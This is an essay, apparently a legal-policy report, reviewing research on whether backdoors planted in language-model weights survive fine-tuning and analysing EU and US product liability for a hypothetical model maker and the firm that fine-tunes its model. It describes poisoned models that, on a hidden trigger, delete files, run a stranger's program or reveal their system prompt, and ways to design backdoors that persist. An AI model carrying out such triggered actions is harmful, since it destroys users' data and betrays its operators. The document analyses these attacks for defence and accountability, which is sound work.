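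They also tried reinforcement learning on a customer-service agent. Three passes over 200 clean tasks raised its task success rate from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. This matches Zhan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning does little to a backdoor. The two teams disagree about supervised training, and their experiments differ in too many ways (the tasks, the malicious act, the trigger, the amount of training) to show why. A fine-tuner who read both papers could reasonably expect anything from a small remnant of the backdoor to a fully working one.

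#### Repeated training and unrelated tasks

Some firms fine-tune a model several times, for different purposes. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, simulated this with three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse when asked to judge whether a film review was positive. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics.

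A simple backdoor mostly faded. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its attack success rate fell from 87% to 4% after training on the clean examples and to 2% after training on the unrelated tasks. Cui and colleagues explain that clean training dilutes or overwrites the link between trigger and response. A backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly worked only about half the time in that model but hardly faded. When the poisoner had prepared the backdoor for later training, its success rate stayed at 99% or 100% in all three models.

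Fine-tuners who try to preserve a base model's abilities may also preserve its backdoor. Training on a new task tends to make a model worse at its old ones, so fine-tuners often mix in some old examples or freeze part of the weights. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prepared backdoor fell to 67% when Cui and colleagues took neither precaution, but stayed at 100% when they took either one.

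In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger, which can occur by chance. Once the input was long enough, their model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions that a product builder gives it. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic, the attack success rate dropped to about 40%, and the model sorted stories almost as well as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% correct against 91.68%). Ordinary training data can easily contain long inputs with proper answers, so the clean examples may have directly trained the model against the backdoor, but it still partly survived.

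### When fine-tuning brings the behaviour out

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the raw text from which a model first learns language. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 0.1% poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to download and run a stranger's program whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without help from the poisoner. All later training used clean data.

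Supervised training made these backdoors stronger. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ran the program at least once in 32 tries on 3% of prompts before supervised training and on 56% afterwards. This is probably because a model trained only on raw text has not yet learned to follow instructions, so it cannot act on the backdoor. Supervised training taught it to issue commands, including the malicious one. Two further rounds of training, one on safety and one on command-line tasks, made little difference. In the largest model, the figure was 92% after supervised training and 93% after these two rounds.

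Birch is probably not in this position. Arden sells access to its model, so it has presumably already taught the model to follow instructions, and a backdoor of this kind would be active before Birch downloaded it. However, a firm that starts from a model trained only on raw text could itself activate the backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning.

A backdoor can also lie dormant in a model that already follows instructions. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on an 8-billion-parameter model. The attack was not designed to target fine-tuning, but the researchers tested its effect. When they fine-tuned the model on programming exercises, the attack success rate never passed 14% and soon fell to zero, but with Wikipedia text it reached 93% within 100 steps and stayed high. Both datasets are popular and harmless, and the researchers do not yet know why one activates the attack and the other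 does not.

A poisoner could deliberately design a backdoor to stay concealed until the next firm fine-tunes the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on image models, lists several earlier designs of this kind. Even a tester who knows the trigger will miss such a backdoor if they try it only on the base model. Arden and Birch would also have a real dispute over whose work caused the harm, since neither the released weights nor Birch's data would have been dangerous alone.

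### Removing a backdoor on purpose

None of the fine-tuners discussed so far was trying to remove a backdoor. The simplest method to try is more training. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the same repairs, and the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting from a model near the end of that run, they then trained on 4,871 examples the model had not seen, and the rate fell to 2%. The new data seems to have helped, but it consisted of failed repairs, and the researchers did not show that the model still performed its task well.

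In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more deliberate method on an 8-billion-parameter model. The defender doesn't know the hidden trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger and carry on with the user's task. The defender hopes this also removes the hidden backdoor.

They ran 115 experiments, each with a different pairing of hidden and known backdoors. A hidden backdoor might, for example, transfer money whenever the user's location was Reykjavik. In 15 experiments the known backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 came out as follows after the first step:

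| Hidden backdoor after the first step | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Gone | 56 |
| Its trigger no longer caused the original act, but the model still recognised it | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In some of the 19 cases, the hidden trigger now set off the behavior from the defender's own backdoor. A firm that tried this method would therefore be wise to choose a harmless behavior and complete the process.

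The second step removed almost all the remaining backdoors. In 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues report in detail, the original attack success rate ended below 5%. This figure somewhat overstates the second step's effect, because in many of these runs the first step had already removed the backdoor. The model lost little of its ordinary ability, about four percentage points in one version of the procedure. Each training run needed only one high-end graphics processor.

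A poisoner can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. With two to four present, the first step erased only 36% of them, though the second step still brought 19 of 21 below the 5% mark. Huang and colleagues also found that backdoors which looked equally strong at release could differ greatly in durability. They replanted five hard-to-remove backdoors using example sessions from a different AI model. All five worked every time when new, but four disappeared after the first step.

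These results are encouraging for a fine-tuner, but they leave a large gap. Huang and colleagues tested their method only on ordinary backdoors, not on any designed to survive further training. A low attack success rate also does not prove that nothing is left, since the researchers still found traces of the old trigger in a cleaned model's intermediate calculations. A defender in Birch's position has a more basic difficulty, because it cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

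### Small models and laboratory triggers

The models in these survival experiments had at most 30 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has more than a trillion. It is unclear how size affects whether a backdoor survives. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better. The file-path trigger worked within 32 tries on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Zhan and colleagues did not find this pattern. Their 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its ordinary backdoor than their 7-billion-parameter model.

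Planting the backdoor also cut the largest model's score on the standard repair tasks from 101 of 300 to 20, so a buyer would probably have rejected it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models are more troubling because they performed about as well as clean ones.

The amount of fine-tuning also varies widely. A small firm like Birch could plausibly run a few thousand updates, while Anysphere may have used about three times as much computing power to adapt Kimi K2.5 as went into the base model. A backdoor may or may not survive that much fine-tuning at the rates reported in these papers.

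The laboratory backdoors were simple. Most had one fixed trigger or a narrow family of triggers, and one malicious act, often a command the model only had to reproduce. Hu and colleagues say it remains open whether a poisoner could plant something more flexible just as durably, such as a habit of writing subtle security holes suited to each customer's code. The poisoners in Zhan and colleagues' experiments also knew what job the fine-tuner would train the model to do and which agent software it would use. Arden's poisoner may not have known that anyone would build a home-computer assistant.

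On this evidence, Birch cannot count on its ordinary training to remove a backdoor from Arden's model, and if a backdoor survives, that does not by itself show that Birch trained the model badly.

### What a 20% rate means over repeated exposure

Cutting an attack success rate from 100% to 20% sounds like a large improvement, but a poisoner may get many attempts. For Birch's customers, a 20% chance per encounter becomes about 89% over ten independent encounters (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The same calculation for other rates from Zhan and colleagues' experiments gives:

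| Attack success rate | After 1 encounter | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (7 billion, after training on new data) | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 7% (30 billion, ordinary backdoor) | 7% | 52% | 97% |
| 20% (7 billion, ordinary backdoor) | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 74% (7 billion, prepared poisoner) | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Independence is a strong assumption that often fails in practice. Zhan and colleagues ran their models without randomness, so the same input always produced the same output. Their 20% means the backdoor activated in 20 of 100 different sessions. Rerunning one of the other 80 sessions ten times would have produced ten harmless results.

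Hu and colleagues' models did include some randomness, but the formula was still far off. With the rare punctuation trigger, their largest model ran the malicious program in 1.8% of single tries. If the tries were independent, about 44% of prompts should have produced it at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²). The actual figure was 10.5%, because some prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did.

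The risk may therefore stay close to 20% for a Birch customer who keeps returning to the same poisoned page in similar circumstances. A better estimate is 89% if the customer meets the trigger on ten different pages while doing different things.

The difference affects how Birch works out what happened. Its 420 victims could be a fifth of 2,100 customers who each encountered the trigger once, or nearly all of about 470 who each encountered it ten times. The difference also affects how Birch should investigate a complaint. If activation depends on the circumstances, an engineer who only reopens the page may never see the backdoor activate, and will need to recreate what the assistant was doing when it read the page.

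## The backdoored model as a defective component

If a backdoor survives fine-tuning, Birch's customers can lose their files even though nobody at Birch was careless. Their best hope is strict liability, which applies only to defective products. A court would have to decide whether a language model is a product, whether a backdoor is a defect, and which company is liable for a defective part. EU law now settles most of these questions. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but they largely agree on who is liable for defective parts, and their rule doesn't favour Arden.

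### Weights as a product in EU law

Software is a product under Article 4 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). This holds whether customers install the software or use it over a network. The recitals, explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, list AI systems as examples of software and treat their developers as manufacturers. Birch's assistant is therefore a product, and Birch is its manufacturer.

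Arden's weights are slightly harder to classify. Information is not a product, and the recitals list media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. A file of weights does nothing until a program loads it, so Arden could argue that it only published information.

This argument is weak. The recitals single out software partly because it can cause damage when it runs, and Birch's customers lost their files because their assistant ran the weights, not from anyone reading them. A component can also be any item, "tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer builds into a product, so a court that hesitated to call bare weights software could still treat them as a component of the assistant.

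### The safety the public may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public is entitled to expect, not what a particular victim expected. Judges consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and any ability to keep learning after release.

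A backdoored assistant clearly fails this test, because nobody who buys an assistant to tidy their files expects a string on a web page to make it delete them. Birch could warn in its terms that the assistant may have inherited hidden behaviour from another firm's model, but this would not help Birch much, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

People may reasonably expect less from a base model, which is mostly for developers. A developer who downloads one knows it will make mistakes, but does not expect somebody to have trained it to obey a secret string.

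The first successful claim should also make the later ones easier. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. For heparin, that reasoning would apply only to the contaminated lots. But every copy of the same version of Birch's assistant contains the same weights, so one customer's proof would help every other customer who uses that version.

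### Who answers for the defective part

Under Article 8, Birch is liable for damage caused by a component it chose to build into its product, and Arden is liable because its defective component made that product defective. The victims can claim the whole loss from either company. Being outside the EU does not exempt Arden, but Birch is easier to sue.

Article 11(1)(f) gives component makers a defence if a product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer. Suppose Arden's model had no backdoor, but Birch let it delete folders without asking the user, and an ordinary mistake deleted someone's photographs. Arden could reasonably say that the fault lay in Birch's design.

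Arden might make the same argument about the backdoor, since the model could not have deleted anything without Birch's permission. However, an assistant that tidies files needs some power to delete them, and Birch's design might have been safe with a sound model. The defence is more plausible if Birch gave the assistant far more power than its job required. The Directive does not specify what happens when a bad component and a bad design both contribute to the defect.

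Arden has another defence if it can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. This would help if somebody had tampered with a copy on a hosting site, but not if the backdoor was already in the file Arden published. A backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning is a difficult case because a court would have to decide whether a hidden tendency to become dangerous is already a defect.

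Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage, so neither company owes a victim less because someone else put the trigger on a web page. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness, which is very close to what happened to Birch's customers.

### Which losses the Directive covers

The Directive protects only natural persons, not companies. Under Article 6, these people can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes.

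| Loss in the Arden and Birch case | Amount | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| 400 households restoring personal files | €600,000 | Yes |
| 20 businesses | €1,000,000 | No |

The Directive therefore covers 37.5% of the total loss. It excludes the businesses' loss, whether they are companies or self-employed people, because their files were for professional use. The businesses may still have claims under national law, such as for breach of contract, which the Directive leaves in place.

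The Directive restricts claims for mixed-use data more than claims for mixed-use physical property. A freelance translator who uses one laptop for work and family life can claim if a defective product damages it, because the Directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. But if the assistant deletes a file that the translator used both privately and professionally, the translator cannot claim for that file. According to the recitals, this rule is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

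The €600,000 figure also depends on every household having had to spend €1,500. A family that can restore its photographs from a free backup may have suffered no material loss. If the photographs are permanently lost, the family may also claim for distress where national law allows it.

Customers cannot claim under the Directive merely because the assistant leaked their passwords. The recitals distinguish the destruction of data from leaks, for which data protection law may provide compensation. They also exclude pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property or data. If a thief used a stolen password to empty a customer's bank account, the customer's loss would probably be purely economic.

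Customers also cannot recover the value of the assistant itself, because the Directive does not cover damage to the defective product. If Birch sold computers with the assistant built in, this exclusion would extend to the computer, because the component that damaged it would be Birch's own. A customer who installed the assistant on another company's computer could claim for damage to that computer.

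Each household's claim is for €1,500, and many people would not sue alone for that amount. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier €500 threshold for property damage, and that consumer organisations can bring claims on behalf of many people at once.

### A base model released before the Directive applies

The Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The old law, from 1985, continues to apply to products placed on the market before that date. (Read literally, neither rule covers a product released on 9 December itself.)

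A base model can fall under the old law while the product built on it falls under the new one. Suppose Arden released its model in June 2026 and Birch launched the assistant in January 2027. Birch is liable under the new law, including for the defective model inside its product. Arden's model was on the market before the new law applied, so the old law would probably govern Arden's liability as its manufacturer.

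The European Union replaced the old law partly because it was unclear what counted as a product in the digital age. The old law also focused on injury and damage to tangible property, so the households would struggle to claim for deleted files. Birch might then be the only company that owes them anything under product liability law, even though the backdoor came from Arden.

Arden could lose this advantage by updating its model. A substantial modification after the deadline can bring an older product under the new rules, and Gibson Dunn warns that an update may have the same effect. The outcome is less clear if Arden leaves the same file online and Birch downloads it in 2027. Arden would say that it placed the model on the market once, in June 2026, while a victim might argue that it supplied a new copy with each download.

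### Whether AI is a product in American law

American product liability is mainly state law, and much of it comes from court decisions. Strict liability generally applies to products but not to services, so a customer usually has to show that an accountant or an architect was careless. Courts have not agreed on which side of this line software falls. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue.)

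The most important ruling on a chatbot so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida issued in 2025. A mother claimed that the chatbot Character.AI was responsible for her son's death. The company argued that it provided a service, but according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because the alleged harm came from defects in its design. The parties have since agreed to settle, so a higher court is unlikely to review the decision.

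Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is one. In California, a federal judge was willing to treat particular features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge in similar litigation held that the platforms were not products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to young users, but on a negligence claim. The court had declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

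More rulings are likely. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a San Francisco court began coordinating twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. The proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that does not mean a judge has decided that ChatGPT is a product.

Legislators could settle the question. A federal bill from 2025, the AI-LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties called in autumn 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. California has passed a narrower law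 that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Birch could not use that defense in a California court, but a victim would still need a legal ground for suing it.

None of the court rulings above concerned a downloadable file of weights. In one respect, such a file looks more like a product than a hosted chatbot does, because Arden hands it over once and has no further part in how it runs. Arden might compare its weights to a book, since American courts have been reluctant to impose product liability for bad information. One court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for dangerous mistakes, but those mistakes misinformed readers, and a backdoor does not work that way.

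### Manufacturing defect or design defect

American courts recognise three types of defect. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's blueprint, such as a crack that makes a drinks bottle explode. A product has a design defect if the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous. It has a warning defect if the manufacturer should have warned customers about a risk that was not obvious.

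The type of defect affects how much a manufacturer's care matters. Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, so a bottle maker can be liable for a defective bottle even if its inspections were excellent. For design defects, most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is much closer to negligence. They judge warnings by whether the manufacturer acted reasonably.

Suppose an intruder added poisoned examples to Arden's training data, giving the released model a backdoor Arden didn't intend. This departure from Arden's plan looks like a manufacturing defect, and Arden would be liable however well it had guarded its data.

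Arden could object that all its copies are identical. In litigation over jaw implants, a trial judge held that a product has a manufacturing defect only if it is worse than other units from the same assembly line. By that test, no copy of Arden's model has a manufacturing defect, because they all contain the same backdoor. On appeal, in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), the Eighth Circuit said that the test does not suit a claim that an entire product line is badly designed. For a backdoor, it makes more sense to compare the model with the one Arden intended to make. Poison in a factory's only tank of syrup would likewise make every bottle depart from the recipe, even if all the bottles were equally bad.

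A language model's blueprint is harder to identify. Ramakrishnan observes that training is an automated search in which developers discover the weights instead of designing them. Nobody has a correct set of weights to compare with the released file. A court could instead compare the model with the developer's aims, such as helping users without harming them. But then almost any harmful mistake would count as a manufacturing defect, and developers would have a reason to set less ambitious safety aims.

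A backdoor largely avoids this problem because the departure can lie in the training data, where an intruder has added examples that Arden did not choose. The argument is weaker if Arden deliberately trained on whatever text it could collect from the web and some of that text was poisoned. Even then, Arden did not intend the poisoning, just as a manufacturer that buys a contaminated ingredient does not intend the contamination.

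#### If Arden planted the backdoor itself

If Arden planted the backdoor on purpose, the model matches Arden's intended design, so the victims would have to argue that the design itself is defective.

Victims should win easily under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces. Once the victim shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. Here the harm is the loss of people's files and passwords, and the safer design is the same model trained without the poisoned examples. It would cost no more and have no disadvantage for an honest user.

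Deliberate sabotage moves a case from strict liability to a test that considers the product's benefits, which seems backwards. In practice, this should do the victims little harm, because a secret instruction to destroy customers' files has no legitimate benefit. The bigger difficulty is that they may not know who planted the backdoor, so they would be wise to allege both types of defect until the evidence shows which applies. Some states also allow a victim to show that a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is true of a backdoored model no matter who planted the backdoor. EU law avoids the problem in a similar way, by using one definition of a defect for every case.

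### The rule that protects makers of sound components

A company that sells a part that isn't defective is usually not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. This rule is usually stated as it appears in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) and reported that every court that had considered the rule had accepted it.

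The case shows why the rule exists. McArthur Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb in a factory press made by Komatsu. The press had a light beam across its front that stopped the machine if anything crossed the beam. But the factory's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the beam had to be off for the line to run. If Komatsu were liable for such decisions, it would have to study every factory that bought its presses. Component makers in other industries would likewise need experts on all their customers' products.

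Under section 5, a component maker is liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The component maker plays a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Technical advice alone does not count as a substantial part. Arden had no role in designing Birch's assistant, so it could be liable only if its model was itself defective.

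#### Du Pont's Teflon and General Electric's silicone

In the Eighth Circuit's jaw implant case, a small firm called Vitek had made implants using Teflon film from the chemical company Du Pont. The implants wore down and damaged patients' bones. Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued Du Pont, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of its material. Du Pont had warned as early as 1967 that it did not make Teflon for medical use, and that published studies had found that Teflon implants wore badly in weight-bearing joints.

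Du Pont won because its film was safe in many other products and Vitek had made the mistake of choosing it for a jaw implant. But the Eighth Circuit distinguished that mistake from a flaw in the component itself, for which the component maker may be strictly liable.

A federal court in Alabama reached a similar result in *In Re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1997), which concerned General Electric's silicone. Four facts helped General Electric: the silicone had many safe uses, the implant makers were experts, they changed the material substantially, and General Electric had little to do with designing the implants.

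Some of these facts would help Arden. Its model has many uses, Birch changed it, and Arden did not help design the assistant. Arden could also argue that the backdoor would be harmless in a program that only writes poems, just as Teflon is harmless in a frying pan.

The comparison fails because nothing was wrong with Du Pont's film. It wore down under pressure, as that material does, and Vitek knew the risk. A backdoored model contains something that should not be there, even in a product where it is harmless. Birch's expertise also matters less than the implant makers' did, because they could test their implants for leaks, whereas Birch does not know which string would trigger the backdoor.

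Birch's fine-tuning does not absolve Arden either. An older comment in the Restatement, which the Alabama court quoted, gives the example of pig iron that another company turns into an unsuitable part for a child's tricycle. The question is whether responsibility for finding the danger has passed to the company that made the changes. It is reasonable to expect a tricycle maker to check the strength of its metal, but much less reasonable to relieve Arden of responsibility for a hidden flaw because Birch trained the model to fill in forms.

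Prompt injection is a closer case. If Arden's model simply tends to follow instructions on web pages, Arden could say that this is a well-known weakness of language models and that Birch should have designed the assistant around it. Arden's position would then be much more like Du Pont's.

#### *Ramos* and raw asbestos

In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California set another limit on the component rule. Flavio Ramos worked in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease, which he blamed on metal fumes and on dust from plaster, sand and other materials. The suppliers relied on the component rule, but the court held that it did not protect them. The materials had allegedly hurt Ramos directly while he used them as the suppliers intended, not through a defective finished product.

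*Ramos* helps Birch's customers only indirectly, because they were using a finished product. The court also stressed that its decision was narrow and that Ramos still had to prove that the materials were defective or that the suppliers should have warned about them.

The court's discussion of an earlier case, *Webb v. Special Electric*, is more useful. A supplier sold raw asbestos to another company, which built it into finished products, and the asbestos allegedly injured someone further down the supply chain. The court distinguished this from an ordinary component case because the dangerous material came from the supplier itself. A backdoor passes through Birch's product in much the same way. The heparin verdict, in which the ingredient supplier was liable alongside Baxter, also supports holding the supplier liable.

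### Purely financial loss

In the United States, a victim who proves all this may still recover nothing for a purely financial loss. Product liability covers harm to people and property, and negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The rule exists partly because a single mistake can cost an enormous number of people money, and partly because businesses can divide such risks in their contracts.

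If Birch's 20 business customers were American, they would probably argue that deleting their files damaged their property. A court might or might not agree. Income they lost while their systems were down, or money a thief took using a stolen password, would be harder to recover in tort. They might do better to rely on their contracts with Birch, unless those contracts exclude the loss.

Ramakrishnan thinks the current rule leaves too large a gap. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone, because the loss is only financial and the agent is not a legal person. He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. An assistant that steals passwords would fit this proposal well, but the victim would still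 have to prove that Arden or Birch was careless.

### The case for relying on negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability as the main basis for claims against AI developers. He argues that product liability is too narrow because it requires a sale or commercial distribution. If Arden carelessly let a thief steal an unreleased model, or used a dangerous model only internally, negligence law could apply but product liability could not. This is a good reason to keep negligence claims available, but it is not an argument against product liability for an assistant that Birch has sold.

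Ramakrishnan also worries that when a developer has done too little testing, product liability would lead juries to look for an alternative design of the weights, when it makes more sense to ask what a careful company would have done. Sharkey had argued in an earlier article that a product liability claim can take account of how a developer cleaned its data and tested its model. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks product liability would sometimes lead juries to misjudge how much those choices matter. A backdoor is an unusually easy case for product liability, however, because the safer alternative is the same model without the backdoor.

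His third objection is that product liability focuses too much on what consumers expect. Developers often have to balance users' interests against other people's, and a test based on what users expect may neglect everyone else. But a backdoor that harms users as well as bystanders involves no such trade-off. Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that European law is arguably different, because it refers to the safety that a person, not just a consumer, may expect.

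The two sides disagree more sharply about how liability affects safety research. Sharkey argues that the threat of lawsuits brings out information about a product's risks and pushes companies to keep testing after its release. Ramakrishnan fears that it discourages companies from investigating dangers, because an investigation creates records that a victim can use against them, and he thinks strict liability makes this worse. Under strict liability, a developer might also prefer to release open weights, because victims of an attack would struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. Under negligence, a court could count that choice against the developer if it was unreasonably risky.

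The concern about records is serious and applies to Arden. Tracing is less of a concern here, because Birch's customers know which product deleted their files and Birch knows which model it used.

A more basic problem with negligence is that when a backdoor is well hidden, everyone except the poisoner may have been careful. Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction. A more aggressive version would require the company to prove that it had been careful. But a company that had taken reasonable care could still win, and its customers would bear the loss.

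Strict liability puts that loss on companies that can insure against it or raise their prices. If Birch had 50,000 customers, the households' €600,000 would come to €12 per customer, whereas without compensation 400 families would lose €1,500 each. This is a strong argument for strict liability even if such liability does nothing to make Birch more careful. Ramakrishnan himself is open to limited strict product liability for especially alarming malfunctions, and an assistant that destroys its owner's files on a stranger's command would be a natural candidate.

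## Base models released free of charge

Arden charged nothing for the weights that Birch downloaded. Under EU law, this may exempt Arden from strict liability and leave Birch to compensate the households alone. That depends mainly on whether Arden released the weights as part of its business.

### The exclusion for free software

The European Union's Product Liability Directive normally makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the product. However, Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software, but only if it is "developed or supplied" without any commercial activity.

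According to Recital 14, lawmakers did not want to hamper innovation or research. Under Recital 15, a company that builds such free software into a product and sells it is liable for any damage the software causes, and the software's supplier is not. Recitals only guide interpretation, but the articles lead to the same result, because Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for every component it chooses to integrate.

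If the exclusion protects Arden, Birch owes the households the full €600,000. Birch cannot use the Directive to recover any of it from Arden, because Article 14 provides recourse only against companies that are liable under the Directive. If Birch goes bankrupt, the households may get nothing from it. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such victims but do not have to.

Despite the exclusion, the households could still sue Arden for negligence, because Article 2(4) preserves claims under national law. They would have to prove that Arden was careless, which is hard when the evidence is inside the company. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but has shelved it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime*.

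### Four free releases

The Directive does not define "commercial activity". A free product can still be supplied commercially, because Article 4 covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Recital 26 gives the example of products that a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign.

| Release | What the text provides | Likely result (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| A university posts weights from a research project | Posting free software on an open repository is not market supply, unless it is part of a commercial activity | Excluded |
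| A non-profit publishes a model | Supply by non-profits is "in principle" not business-related | Excluded, unless the non-profit also sells services based on the model |
| Arden publishes weights and sells hosted access | Free supply can be commercial | Covered |
| An anonymous user re-uploads Arden's weights | No specific rule | The user is excluded, but Arden's position does not change |

Recital 26 also treats products made for a publicly funded service as commercial. A university that posts a model alongside a research paper is probably not acting commercially, but one that builds a model for public hospitals may be.

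A court would probably see Arden's free release as a sign of commercial activity, because the free weights bring in customers, who can try the model at no cost and then pay Arden to run it. Arden's best argument against this is that Recital 14 gives only two examples of commercial supply, and neither fits: charging a price, and asking for personal data and using it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. But the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on software security, treat an intention to make money from related services as a sign of commercial activity.

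Article 2(2) excludes software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. This wording is flawed because, read literally, it would exclude Arden's model as soon as a hobbyist who isn't running a business re-uploaded a copy. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, since any company could then escape liability when a stranger reposted its files. It makes more sense to judge each supplier by its own conduct. If the hobbyist added the backdoor, though, Arden can show that its own file was clean, and Birch is the only company left to sue.

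### Whether weights are open-source software

Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, copy, study, change and redistribute. A model has no exact equivalent of source code, the text that programmers write. The closest is the training data together with the code that turned it into weights. Many developers publish the weights but keep the data and code private.

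On a strict reading, weights alone are like a finished program without its source code, because nobody can rebuild the model or fully study how it was made. On a more generous reading, weights are what people work with when they change a model, as Birch did. The EU's AI Act supports the generous reading. It exempts some openly licensed models from documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data. Even so, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the definition of an open-source model as ambiguous.

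Licences can also restrict who may use a model. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires the very largest companies to ask for separate permission. Meta calls Llama open source, but an article on the legal site Lawfare calls it "open-access" because of restrictions like this. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) consider the whole division of AI into open and closed a dangerous oversimplification borrowed from ordinary software.

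The strict reading would make some backdoors easier to find because it would reward developers for publishing their training data. A buyer could then at least search that data for poisoned examples.

The label matters less under the Directive than this debate suggests. If Arden's release is commercial, the exclusion does not apply even if the model is fully open. A university whose release is not commercial has a second defence, because Article 11 protects a manufacturer that never placed its product on the market, and the Directive defines placing a product on the market as a commercial act. The label mainly affects how easily the university can win, because Recital 14's helpful statements about repositories and non-profits apply only to free and open-source software, and under Article 11 the university would have to prove its defence.

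### The argument for protecting the giver

The argument for shielding those who release free software and models from liability has three premises: their work benefits many people, they cannot charge for the risk, and they would stop releasing it if the law made them pay for the harm it caused.

The first premise is true. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites an audit of 1,067 codebases, 96% of which contained open-source code. But a large public benefit does not explain why 400 households should bear a harm that comes with it.

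The second premise is strongest for volunteers. XZ Utils is a free compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers, and for years one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021, someone using the name JiaT75 built trust by contributing to the project, while other accounts pressed Collin to hand over control. JiaT75 gained the power to change the code in January 2023 and released an update with a hidden backdoor in February 2024. Another developer noticed it before it spread widely. Strict liability could have made Collin pay for a fraud committed against him, with no income from the project to cover it.

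Arden is in a much better position than Collin, because it earns money from hosting and can buy insurance. Its one serious complaint is that it cannot tell how many products contain its model and cannot withdraw the weights. If 50 companies each caused the same household losses as Birch, Arden could face claims of €30 million for files it gave away. An insurer would find this risk hard to price.

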